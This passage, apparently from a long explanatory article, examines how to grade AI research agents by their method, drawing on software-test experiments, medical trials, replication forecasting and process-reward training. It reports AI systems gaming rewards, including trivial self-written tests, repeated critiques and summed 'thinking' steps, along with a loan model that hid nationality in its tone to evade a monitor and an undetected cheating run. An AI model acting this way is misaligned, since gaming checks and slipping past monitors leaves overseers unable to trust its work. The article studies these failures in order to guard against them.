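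Some of the neglect may also be harmless. Agents left evidence unused in 82% of trajectories on tasks with a known procedure and 60% on tasks that required hypotheses. Yet they did best on the tasks with a known procedure, and the strongest agents approached perfect scores on some of them. A person following a reliable procedure doesn't need to reconsider their beliefs after every step. Ignored evidence is more worrying in work like the probe study, where the agent has to find out what its instrument is measuring.

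To test whether better guidance would help, Ríos-García and colleagues started agents partway through an earlier successful attempt. On tasks with a known procedure, one or two successful steps were enough to improve performance. On tasks that required hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The surrounding software made little difference either, so Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that developers will have to change how they train the models.

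That conclusion rests on GPT-4o, released in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, both released in 2025. All three are well behind current models. Shi and colleagues included much newer agents, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Average revision scores for the five models that received one ranged from 0.43 to 0.67, so these agents repaired or explained roughly half of their contradicted ideas. The two studies measured different things on different tasks, so their figures can't show how much agents have improved, but the revision scores suggest that newer agents still leave many contradictions unresolved.

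### What the record leaves out

Even a complete log of actions can lack the reasons for them. Claude Opus 5 averaged an experiment score of 0.08 on PostTrainBench, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.5. This gap probably reflects what was logged more than how the models did research. Shi and colleagues note that a model whose record omits its reasoning scores low because its checks can't be linked to any written prediction. Their method can't distinguish an agent that reasoned privately from one that didn't reason at all. There is also less to score when an agent adjusts numerical settings and expresses its ideas only through the values it tries.

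A developer could require agents to write down their reasoning, but what they write might not be what drove their choices. Graders can investigate this by changing the evidence and seeing whether the agent's conclusion changes with it. A log of the agent's actions is more reliable, as long as every action passes through the software that keeps the log. The cheating run that went undetected shows how one missing file can defeat the check.

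Another limit is the number of calls to the grading model, a median of 652 per run. That is practical for a company deciding whether to trust one report on a probe, but scoring 10,000 training attempts would take about 6.5 million calls. Shi and colleagues therefore consider the method suited to evaluating finished runs, not to supplying a training reward. They designed it to resist agents that know how it works. For example, it gives no credit for admitting an error unless the agent also changes what it does. But the agents in their study had no information about the method, so none of them had tried to beat it.

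## How far sound method predicts true conclusions

Graders may catch every error in a study, and agree about all of them, without learning whether its conclusion is true. The errors may not have affected the result, or something easier to observe may predict the truth of the conclusion just as well. In the probability model above, unsound studies found support for false claims eight times as often as sound ones did, but those rates were invented. Measuring real rates requires research with checkable conclusions, so the evidence comes from software, medicine and social science.

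### What a score adds to what people already know

Psychologists use the term incremental validity for how much a new measure improves a prediction beyond what they could already predict. A score for method can correlate with true conclusions and still have no incremental validity. Suppose that careful agents also take longer over their work. Studies with true conclusions would then tend to get higher method scores from a grader, but a company that had already recorded working time might learn nothing more from the scores about whether the conclusions are true.

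Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, write this as

Δ(S) = m(E | T, C, S) − m(E | T, C)

Here E is the true outcome, T the publicly visible result, C the cost of the work, and S the grader's score for the steps. The function m measures how well the facts after the bar predict E. The value of the score is how much better someone can predict the true outcome from the visible result, the cost and the score than from the visible result and the cost alone.

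The main choice for m is AUC, which is the same measure as the probe's AUROC. If Δ is 0.05, the score makes a prediction five percentage points more likely to rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

The comparison is only fair if E is a sealed outcome, meaning that neither the agent nor the grader has seen it or anything that determines it. Many process scores don't meet this condition. For example, *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rates how well research agents choose directions, carry them out and respond to feedback, but these ratings are calculated largely from the same automatic test that scores the final result. The ratings are useful for diagnosis, since they showed that GPT-5.5 was better at carrying out its ideas and Gemini 3.1 Pro at recovering from setbacks, even though the two had similar final scores. However, a correlation between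 such ratings and the final score would arise partly because both come from the same test.

### An experiment with a sealed outcome

Yan and colleagues gave three small open models, acting as agents, 158 tasks from seven Python projects. In each task, the agent received a copy of the software with a known bug and had to write a test that would fail because of the bug and pass once someone fixed it. The agent could run its test on the faulty software but never saw the fix. The models produced 1,255 trajectories.

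The visible result was whether the test failed on the faulty software, as it should. In 722 cases it did. The sealed outcome also required the test to pass on the repaired software, pass again when repeated, and still fail after an unrelated change. Only 208 of these 722 tests (29%) met this standard.

Five graders then read every trajectory without being told either result and rated the work from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as whether the agent had reproduced the bug. Yan and colleagues averaged the ratings, fitted each prediction on all but one of the software projects, and tested it on the one left out. The table gives the gain in AUC, with 95% intervals in brackets. Each grader's name includes its size in billions of weights.

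| Grader | AUC of the score alone | Added to visible result and cost | Added when behaviour counts are also known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.642 | 0.014 (−0.011 to 0.050) | 0.010 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.676 | 0.020 (−0.014 to 0.060) | 0.006 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.665 | 0.023 (−0.006 to 0.065) | 0.008 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning first | 0.700 | 0.018 (−0.012 to 0.057) | 0.010 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.728 | 0.050 (0.013 to 0.095) | 0.020 (−0.001 to 0.048) |

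All five scores predicted the sealed outcome better than chance, but only the largest grader added an amount distinguishable from zero. Its lead over each of the other four was statistically significant. Gemma 3 27B, a grader from another family, added almost the same amount (0.049).

Even the largest grader's score would have looked far more valuable if the analysis had left out measures of resource use, such as the amount of text and the number of turns. Added to the visible result alone, the grader's score raised AUC from 0.668 to 0.820. The resource measures raised it to 0.826 without any grader.

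The last column includes eight simple counts of behaviour, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its test. The grader contributes less once these counts are included, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the counts can replace most of its contribution. Their figures suggest a different explanation. Adding the counts to the visible result and cost raised AUC only from 0.826 to 0.827, so they supplied almost none of the grader's information. The grader's contribution shrank because adding the counts to the prediction that already used the grader lowered AUC from 0.876 to 0.847. The counts may have meant different things in different projects, which made predictions for a new project less accurate.

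The score was most useful where the visible result was least informative. Among the 722 tests that failed on the faulty software, it improved on prediction from cost alone by 0.103. Of the tests with above-median scores, 42% met the sealed standard, compared with 17% of the rest. This is encouraging for research such as the probe study, where a lack of alarms could mean either an honest model or a poor probe.

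Less encouragingly, the gain came mostly from the weakest agent. The score added 0.110 on its trajectories, but only 0.020 and 0.012 on those of the two larger agents. Yan and colleagues point out that the visible result and cost were much less informative about the weakest agent's work. However, the grader also had eight times as many weights as that agent, and only about twice as many as the largest one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but if the grader's advantage over the agent matters, scores will be least useful for agents as capable as their graders.

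The largest grader appeared much more skilled when Yan and colleagues told it the visible result. The AUC of its score rose by 0.103, to 0.831. But anyone using the score would already know that result, and the score's contribution beyond the result and the cost was about the same (0.056, compared with 0.050 before). A developer who reported only the AUC would have mistaken the grader's repetition of the visible result for insight into the work. Showing the grader the real fix made no clear difference.

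Hiding the agent's tool output made no clear difference to the largest grader either, so the grader may have relied mainly on the agent's own account. That is a weakness if agents misreport what they did.

A grader's consistency was a poor guide to its usefulness. Yan and colleagues ran two of the graders three times with some randomness, and the 14B grader was more consistent than the 32B one (reliability of 0.88 versus 0.81) but contributed less.

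The largest grader's score helped in deciding which work to distrust. Someone who rejected half of the trajectories would keep 97.1% of the good tests with the score and 93.3% without it. The score was little help in choosing the best of several attempts at the same task.

These figures should not be applied directly to research. All the models were small, and today's far more capable graders might add more. Two of the seven projects supplied 91% of the good tests, so it is uncertain how well the result would transfer even to other software. Also, a program can determine whether a software test works, which is seldom possible for a research conclusion.

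### The record from medical trials

Medical researchers have studied the value of sound method for decades without knowing the true effect of any treatment. They collect meta-analyses, each combining several trials of the same treatment, and compare the trials that used a safeguard with those that didn't. If the trials without it consistently report larger benefits, bias is a likely explanation.

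Researchers usually measure a treatment's benefit with the odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a lower one means a benefit. Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues (1995), in *Empirical evidence of bias*, compared 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses on pregnancy and childbirth. Trials that failed to conceal upcoming treatment assignments gave odds ratios 41% lower than trials that concealed them well. If well-concealed trials gave a ratio of 0.80, poorly concealed ones would give about 0.80 × 0.59 = 0.47, so a modest benefit would look like a large one. Such a bias is plausible because staff who know which treatment comes next can steer sicker patients away from it. Trials that were not double-blind, meaning that patients or staff could know who received which treatment, gave ratios 17% lower than double-blind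 trials.

Later studies have found smaller effects or none. Balk and colleagues examined 276 trials in *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002) and found that neither concealment nor double-blinding was associated with the size of the effect, according to the review *Quality of studies included*.

The most careful study of blinding is *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND. It compared 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses and examined the blinding of patients, healthcare providers and outcome assessors separately. For all three groups, estimated treatment effects were on average no different with blinding than without it. The researchers had expected blinding to matter most where assessors had to use their judgment, as in rating depression,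 but found no such pattern.

Experiments within a single trial give a different answer. Some trials have had both blinded and unblinded assessors rate the same outcomes, so the patients and treatments are identical:

| Missing safeguard | Comparison | Exaggeration of the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed assignments | Between trials, Schulz and colleagues | 41% |
| Concealed assignments | Between trials, Moustgaard and colleagues | About 10% |
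| Blinded assessors, subjective outcomes | Between trials, Moustgaard and colleagues | None on average (between 14% too favourable and 18% too unfavourable) |
| Blinded assessors, subjective outcomes | Within the same trials, reviews cited by Moustgaard and colleagues | 36% |

Comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial gives better evidence that blinding can matter than comparing separate trials, because trials that skip blinding may differ in other ways. They may accept a wider range of patients and supervise treatment less closely. If this makes the treatment work less well, it could hide the exaggeration caused by the lack of blinding. But few trials use both kinds of assessor, and researchers may have already expected a problem in those that do. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend continuing to blind trials until someone has repeated their study.

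The direction of the bias also depends on what a trial measures. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports that odds ratios for harm were about a third lower in trials that did not blind patients. A lack of blinding can therefore make a drug look safer, even if blinding has little effect on measured benefits on average.

### Why a total score can hide the flaw that matters

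A grader who adds up a study's safeguards to score its quality can be badly misled, because the conclusion the high-quality studies support can depend on the scale used. Peter Jüni and colleagues showed this in 1999 by using 25 published quality scales to sort 17 trials that compared a newer form of the blood thinner heparin with the standard one for preventing clots after surgery. With six of the scales, the low-quality trials favoured the newer drug while the high-quality ones found no significant advantage. With seven others the reverse was true, and with the remaining 12 the two groups gave similar results.

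The total scores had no significant association with the results, but blinding the assessors did. Trials with unblinded assessors exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by 35% on average, though the interval ran from 1% to 57%. An earlier study by Emerson, Burdick and colleagues (1990) also found no relation between total quality scores and treatment differences in 107 trials.

One reason is that many scales include items unrelated to bias. As *Quality of studies included* points out, a scale may give credit for calculating the required sample size, which affects a trial's precision, or for clearly describing which patients were eligible, which helps doctors decide whom the results apply to. Both are good practice, but neither stops staff from influencing which group a patient joins.

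Irrelevant items also dilute the relevant ones. Suppose a scale has ten items that vary equally and independently, and only one affects bias. The correlation between the total and that item is 1/√10, or 0.32, so the total explains only 10% of the item's variation. A trial can score nine out of ten and still lack the one safeguard that affects bias. Totals work better if every item matters about equally, but flaws that push results in opposite directions will still cancel out.

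Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern among their five criteria. Specificity (whether a test targets the particular bug) predicted the sealed outcome better alone, with an AUC of 0.753, than the average of all five did (0.728). The grader's own overall mark predicted it less well than either (0.705). Since specificity was the best of five criteria, its lead may be partly luck. Storing the separate ratings takes almost no effort, though, and lets a developer check later which of them predicted the outcome.

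A single safeguard may not predict bias. Concealment made no significant difference in Jüni and colleagues' 17 trials, and a safeguard can matter only if the flaw it prevents could have changed the result. In the probe study, a control test that separates obedience from truth prevents a known cause of false conclusions. Tidy code and a clear definition of lying also help, but no number of points for them can make up for leaving out that test.

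### Forecasting which studies replicate

Social scientists often use replication as a proxy for whether a finding is true. They repeat a study with new data and see whether the finding appears again. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, replicated studies on a large scale and tested whether people or machines could predict the results. It drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

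Tyner and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that replications of 80.8 of 164 papers, or 49.3%, gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. The count is fractional because some papers had several claims. The rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 ways of defining success, so a forecaster's measured skill depends partly on which definition the researchers choose.

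People were reasonably good at forecasting which findings would replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods, a prediction market and forecasts combined after a structured discussion. Both achieved a median AUC of 0.76, but the test used only 37 replications, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9. A smaller project, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), also found some predictive power, but concluded that running the replication is much more informative.

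*Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) describes three SCORE systems built to predict what human experts would say about a claim, based partly on features of the paper that made it. The systems matched the experts' overall pattern of judgments modestly well, but could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. A grader trained to imitate reviewers could fail in the same way, agreeing with them overall without learning whatever makes their judgments informative.

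More recent systems do better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science started a public competition in which teams estimated the probability that each claim would replicate. It graded the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
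|---|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate of the top-rated fifth of claims | About 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate of the bottom-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |

The median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. Before the second round, teams received the first round's results, which came from the same SCORE programme. The third round used studies of health behaviour, and the forecasts became less reliable, especially the most confident ones. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have expected too many successes, because the replication rate had dropped from 55% to 46%, but it warns against concluding much from 41 claims. Still, one would expect these results if the systems had partly learned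 patterns specific to one collection of studies.

These forecasts are weaker evidence for judging research by its method than they seem, because the forecasters also knew what each study claimed. They could have doubted a finding because it was implausible, without noticing any flaw in the study's method. To measure how much knowing the method improves forecasts, someone would have to compare forecasts based on the claim alone with forecasts based on both the claim and the method.

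SCORE researchers tested whether papers' results could be reproduced from the original data, whether they survived other reasonable analyses, and whether they replicated in new data. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) compared such measures and found them only weakly related, according to the Center for Open Science. A grader who reruns the agent's code and gets the same AUROC has therefore learned little about how well the probe would do on new dialogues.

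Replication can also miss a wrong conclusion, because any team that built similar dialogues would get the same high AUROC from a probe that detects only obedience.

### Fields with no replications

Some of these methods work without a known truth. A company could copy the trials with two kinds of assessor by having two groups label the same dialogues and telling only one group what the probe had indicated. Any systematic difference between the groups' labels would show how much that knowledge influences people, even if nobody knew which labels were right. The company could also remove a safeguard, for example by letting some test dialogues into the training data, and measure how much the AUROC changes. This would show which safeguards can change the finding and so deserve the most weight from a grader.

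The company could also measure incremental validity on a related question whose answer can be checked. Graders could score many probe studies, and the company could then run each probe on stress tests that neither the agents nor the graders had seen. The scores would have shown some value if they were better than the reported AUROC and the study's cost at predicting which probes passed. The company should keep the test results from the graders and report which grader it used and what that grader saw, since both changed the results in Yan and colleagues' experiment.

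Nobody can use the 41% from childbirth trials or the 0.050 from software tests to decide how much to trust a probe study. For the claim that a model will not deceive its users once deployed, E is missing from the formula, so nobody can calculate Δ. A grader validated on stress tests might still be useful for that claim, but this assumes that the two questions are similar enough. Forecasts seem to have become less reliable even between one set of behavioural studies and another, where replications were available to reveal the problem.

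Comparing studies also reveals only flaws that some studies have and others lack. Schulz and colleagues could detect the effect of poor concealment because other trials had concealed their assignments properly. If every probe study relies on scripted lies, comparing them will not show how much that choice distorts their conclusions.

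## Turning judgments of method into a training reward

A company can use a grader's scores to decide which of its agents' reports to trust. It can also train the agents on those scores, but this requires a much better grader. The first grader in the probability model passed 40% of unsound studies. If an agent makes eight unsound attempts at the same task, and the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 1 − 0.6^8, or 98%. Training then makes the choices behind that attempt more likely, so the agent gradually learns to make the mistakes that the grader misses.

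### Step labels in mathematics

Researchers first compared process and outcome rewards on mathematics, where people can check both the steps and the answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models on school word problems. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong. A model trained to imitate people's written solutions got 22.3% wrong, so supervising the steps hardly improved the answers.

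It improved the reasoning more. When the outcome-trained model reached the right answer, 19.8% of its solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the other model. Both figures are rough because raters often disagreed about what counted as an error.

Uesato and colleagues also trained models to score solutions. One, a process reward model, learned from solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake. Another learned only from whether the final answers were right, yet its scores matched the annotators' step labels more closely than they matched the final-answer labels. This fits Jia and colleagues' theorem that models can learn the value of steps from outcomes, though Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to these problems.

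Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and far more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and found a clearer advantage. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A process reward model trained on these labels then picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and was right 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, where it picked from 100 solutions, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on outcomes. Lightman and colleagues call this a negative alignment tax, because the method they consider safer also performed better.

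But they used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so that model had no chance to learn how to exploit the scores. The labellers also knew the right answer to each problem, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings, and the graders in the probe study could not have that help.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried process reward models and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a model trained to reason, gives three reasons. First, a single step in general reasoning is hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a model trained on another model's scores inevitably learns to exploit them, and retraining the grader takes substantial resources. DeepSeek still found process reward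 models good at ranking finished answers and did not rule out the approach. It relied instead on checking final answers, which it admits is less suitable for open-ended tasks.

### Process rewards since 2025

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that outcome rewards give a model as much for guessing an answer and checking that it fits as for deriving it. This is partly why developers have kept returning to process rewards. The paper conjectures that the equal reward is also why models take such shortcuts, and suggests penalising the process as well as the outcome.

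Several recent systems have a language model check work against a rubric and combine the result with an outcome reward. *Dr.Credit* (2026) trains research agents by crediting each search or other tool call for the new evidence it contributes towards rubric items. *SciLENS* (2026) compares the agent's final answer with a known one and also scores whether its early planning broke the question into the right parts.

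DeepSeek's third objection still applies. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that earned process reward when its critiques resembled those written by people. Late in training, it began repeating the same critique, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, until the researchers told the grader to check for repetition. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. Its process reward also rose while its outcome reward fell.

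The researchers fixed the video agent by reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between the 20th and 30th training updates. On three types of task, it then did about as well as an agent trained on outcomes alone (0.568 versus 0.559). On a fourth, it improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for the outcome-trained agent. So process rewards can help early in training even if they do harm later.

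This remedy needs an outcome reward to fall back on, and the diagnosis also needed one. If the company rewarded its agent only for the steps of the probe study, it would see the process reward rise and nothing fall, just as it would if the training were working.

### Combining the scores of many steps

A developer who scores each step has to combine the scores into one reward, and the rule for combining them can matter more than the grader's accuracy. Suppose a study has 20 steps, each scored from 0 to 1, and one step has a fatal flaw, such as training a probe on the test dialogues.

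| Rule | 19 perfect steps and one fatal flaw | The same, plus 20 harmless steps | 20 sound steps scored 0.98 | 40 sound steps scored 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19 | 39 | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The mean gives the worthless study almost full marks, and the agent can raise both the sum and the mean by adding steps that do nothing. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained with summed scores on mathematical problems learned to write only "thinking" steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. The paper replaces the sum with a minimum, so the credit for a step is the lowest score from that step onwards. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, the first step gets 2.7 under the sum but 0.1 under the minimum.

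Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, treating each as the probability that the step is correct. They note that this slightly favours short solutions. In their experiment, the product and the minimum did about equally well (78.2% and 77.6%), but they used the scores only to choose among finished solutions.

If a study's score is the minimum of its step scores, a single false alarm can reduce it to 0. A grader that wrongly fails 5% of sound steps, with independent mistakes, will give a score of 0 to 64% of sound 20-step studies. An agent that repairs four of a study's five fatal flaws also gains no reward, so it has little to learn from.

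A weighted average is a common compromise. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) multiplies each criterion's score by a weight for its importance, then divides the total by the sum of the weights. But even if one of ten criteria counts five times as much as each of the others, a study that fails only that one still scores 9/14, or 0.64.

It seems better to take the minimum score over the few steps that could invalidate the conclusion and average the rest, though someone still has to decide which steps those are. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) score research proposals similarly in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*. They average a proposal's novelty and relevance across its ideas but take the minimum for feasibility, because one infeasible phase can make the whole project fail.

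### Training a model to write research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on judgments of research plans without running any experiments. This is close to the company's situation, since it can judge the agent's plan but can't observe whether the conclusion is true. The method works as follows:

1. A language model reads a published paper and extracts a research goal, a list of 15 features that a good plan must have, and a reference solution. It does this for up to three ideas per paper.
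2. Another model cuts each list to ten items and keeps the best example from each paper. The machine-learning training set contains 6,872 goals.
3. The model in training, Qwen3 30B, sees only the goal and writes several plans.
4. A frozen copy of the same model grades each plan. It can see the rubric and the reference solution, which makes grading easier than planning.
5. For each rubric item, the grader lists any of seven general guidelines that the relevant part of the plan violates, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The item counts as satisfied only if the list is empty.
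6. The reward is the share of items satisfied, minus 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required format.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares the group of plans written for the same goal. It subtracts the group's average reward from each plan's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the plan.

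Suppose four plans earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is √((0.04 + 0 + 0 + 0.04)/4), or 0.14. The advantages are therefore about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. (Goel and colleagues used groups of eight.)

Because the comparison is relative, four poor plans with rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 would have the same advantages. Training would encourage the best of them just as strongly, even though it satisfied only three items in ten. Small grading errors can matter too. If four equally good plans each deserve 0.6, but the grader wrongly rejects one item in one of them, that plan's advantage is −1.7, a bigger penalty than the worst plan received in the first example.

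Goel and colleagues added the word limit because early versions of the training made the plans much longer. A longer plan is likely to mention more of the features on the rubric, and language models also tend to rate long answers higher. With the limit, a plan that satisfies eight items but runs to 800 words earns −0.2.

### What the experts preferred

To test the result, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, and each had 45 minutes per pair. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. They also considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan, which is encouraging given that a language model wrote the items.

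| Question put to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan addresses the requirements better? | 77.1% |
| Which plan would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which plan is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which plan makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which plan is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated and harder to follow, as the last two rows show. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the grader, which was poor at judging cost and effort. As training went on, the grader rated the plans as more and more efficient, while a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, rated them as less efficient.

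The two graders also began to disagree about overall quality. After about 120 training steps, the frozen copy's scores kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose as fast. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. A company training the most capable model available would have no stronger model to use as a check, and the researchers say it would need human experts instead.

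Another result suggests that the score depends heavily on how a plan is written. Claude judged that the reference solutions, which summarise what the papers' authors did, satisfied only 24.1% of the rubric items, while plans from a smaller model trained with this method satisfied 29.7%. Goel and colleagues attribute the low score to the summaries being vague and leaving out important details. That is probably right, but it means that a plan known to have worked can score worse than an untested one.

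Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' answers about research outcomes are forecasts. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they used experts' preferences in place of results. The study therefore shows that training on a rubric can produce plans that experts consider sounder, but it does not show that those plans lead to true conclusions more often.

Rubrics taken from published papers also omit whatever checks those papers missed. A rubric extracted from earlier work on lie detection would include a test that separates obedience from truth only if some paper had already used one.

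### Rewarding good steps or new directions

Two reward schemes from 2026 differ in what they count as good research. *CoGTRL* (Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues, 2026) rewards steps that look scientifically sound and useful. Kargupta and colleagues' optional process reward favours steps that explore something new and contribute to the final proposal.

In CoGTRL, a model receives a research goal and some constraints, and writes a method step by step. Before each step it writes a short "trace" explaining why the step should help. OpenAI's o3-mini scores the method steps from 1 to 5 on six criteria:

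- fit with the goal and constraints
- scientific plausibility
- novelty
- testability
- feasibility and scalability
- potential impact

It scores the traces separately, on criteria such as causal reasoning and attention to alternatives. Only some of the criteria for steps have much to do with soundness.

To encourage traces that help, Kumbhar and colleagues add an "uplift" reward:

uplift = step score × σ(trace score − 0.6)

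Both scores run from 0 to 1 here, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For a given step score, the best possible trace earns 1.7 times as much uplift as the worst. However, the formula doesn't measure whether the trace influenced the step, so a model could decide on a good step first, add an impressive explanation afterward, and still earn the full uplift.

Kumbhar and colleagues offer some evidence that the traces matter. One trained model assigned an average probability of 0.63 to each token of its steps when it was given the matching traces, 0.53 without traces, and 0.47 with traces from another problem. This shows that traces and steps are related, though it could be because a trace often states the next step. The quality of the methods also fell when the model worked without traces, from 52.6 to 49.5 points in one case, but this may be because the model was trained with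 them.

Experts preferred CoGTRL's methods in 71.4% of comparisons, almost the same rate as for Goel and colleagues' plans. The models were small, with three billion parameters, and again nobody carried out the methods. Kumbhar and colleagues accept that rubric scores may not capture real scientific validity.

Kargupta and colleagues train agents to write long-term research proposals. "Night science" refers to the loose, intuitive side of discovery, as opposed to the orderly testing of "day science". An agent takes up to five actions, each of which can be searching the literature, simulating a debate, challenging an assumption or writing. The process reward scores each intermediate action for exploration (how much it differs from earlier actions) and contribution (how much it improved the final proposal). A grader marks both from 1 to 5, and the scheme converts the marks to a scale from −1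 to 1 and averages the two for each action.

The appendix confirms that every unused action scores −1, to discourage agents from stopping too soon. With N actions out of a possible N_max, the process reward is

R = (sum of the action scores − (N_max − N)) / N_max

Suppose an agent takes three good actions, each scoring 0.5, and stops. Its process reward is (1.5 − 2)/5, or −0.1. If it adds two weak actions that each score −0.5, the equivalent of 2 out of 5, the reward rises to (1.5 − 1)/5, or +0.1. Any extra action that scores above the minimum increases the process reward, and one that scores the minimum leaves it unchanged. The final reward is the average of the process and outcome rewards, so adding these two weak actions raises it if they lower the outcome reward by less than 0.2. The formula creates this incentive, but that doesn't establish that the trained agents acted on it.

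Averaging over only the actions taken would remove the incentive, since the two weak actions would lower the reward from 0.5 to 0.1. But an agent could then earn the highest reward by stopping after one excellent action. In empirical research, rerunning a probe to check whether an improvement was real would also lower an agent's exploration score, because repeating a measurement is redundant by design.

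Kargupta and colleagues trained their main models without the process reward, but they also compared training with and without it. In that comparison, language models judged each agent's proposal against one reconstructed from a funded project. The table shows how often the agents' proposals won.

| Agent | Predicted citations: outcome reward only / with process reward | Originality: outcome reward only / with process reward |
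|---|---|---|
| Night Science agent | 29.9% / 26.2% | 56.3% / 61.6% |
| Same actions, without creativity levels | 24.9% / 2.1% | 46.6% / 6.5% |
| Creativity levels that only change randomness | 11.5% / 10.4% | 19.8% / 13.3% |

The process reward made the main agent's proposals more original, as one would expect from a reward for exploration, but it lowered their predicted impact and made them less varied. In one example, the agent trained with it proposed lectures containing deliberate errors for students to find. The idea was distinctive, but the proposal included unverifiable numerical claims and poorly justified measures of success. The process reward badly hurt the performance of the agent without creativity levels. The outcome reward here is a model's opinion of the proposal, so these results compare two kinds of judgment, neither of which tests whether the proposal's claims are true.

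### Judging each step by foresight

Even if a developer scores steps separately, ordinary reinforcement learning connects them. The algorithm credits each step with its own reward and with the rewards that follow, so an agent can learn to do something now that makes later scores easier to earn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their alternative, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes what each step is trained to maximise:

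- Ordinary training: the reward for this step + the expected rewards for all later steps
- MONA: the reward for this step + an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later

The overseer makes the estimate without seeing what the step led to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer finds convincing beforehand.

In the probe study, suppose the agent chooses between varied dialogues and easy ones. The overseer gives the varied dialogues 0.8 and the easy ones 0.7. The agent later receives a reward equal to its AUROC, which is 0.6 with the varied dialogues and 0.95 with the easy ones. Ordinary training favours the easy dialogues because their total reward is higher, at 1.65 against 1.4. MONA favours the varied ones because the later AUROC has no effect on the choice of dialogues.

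Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in three settings. In one, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A grader rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its code did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

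Another model had to decide on loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone, which the monitor did not detect. The model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and was about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality.

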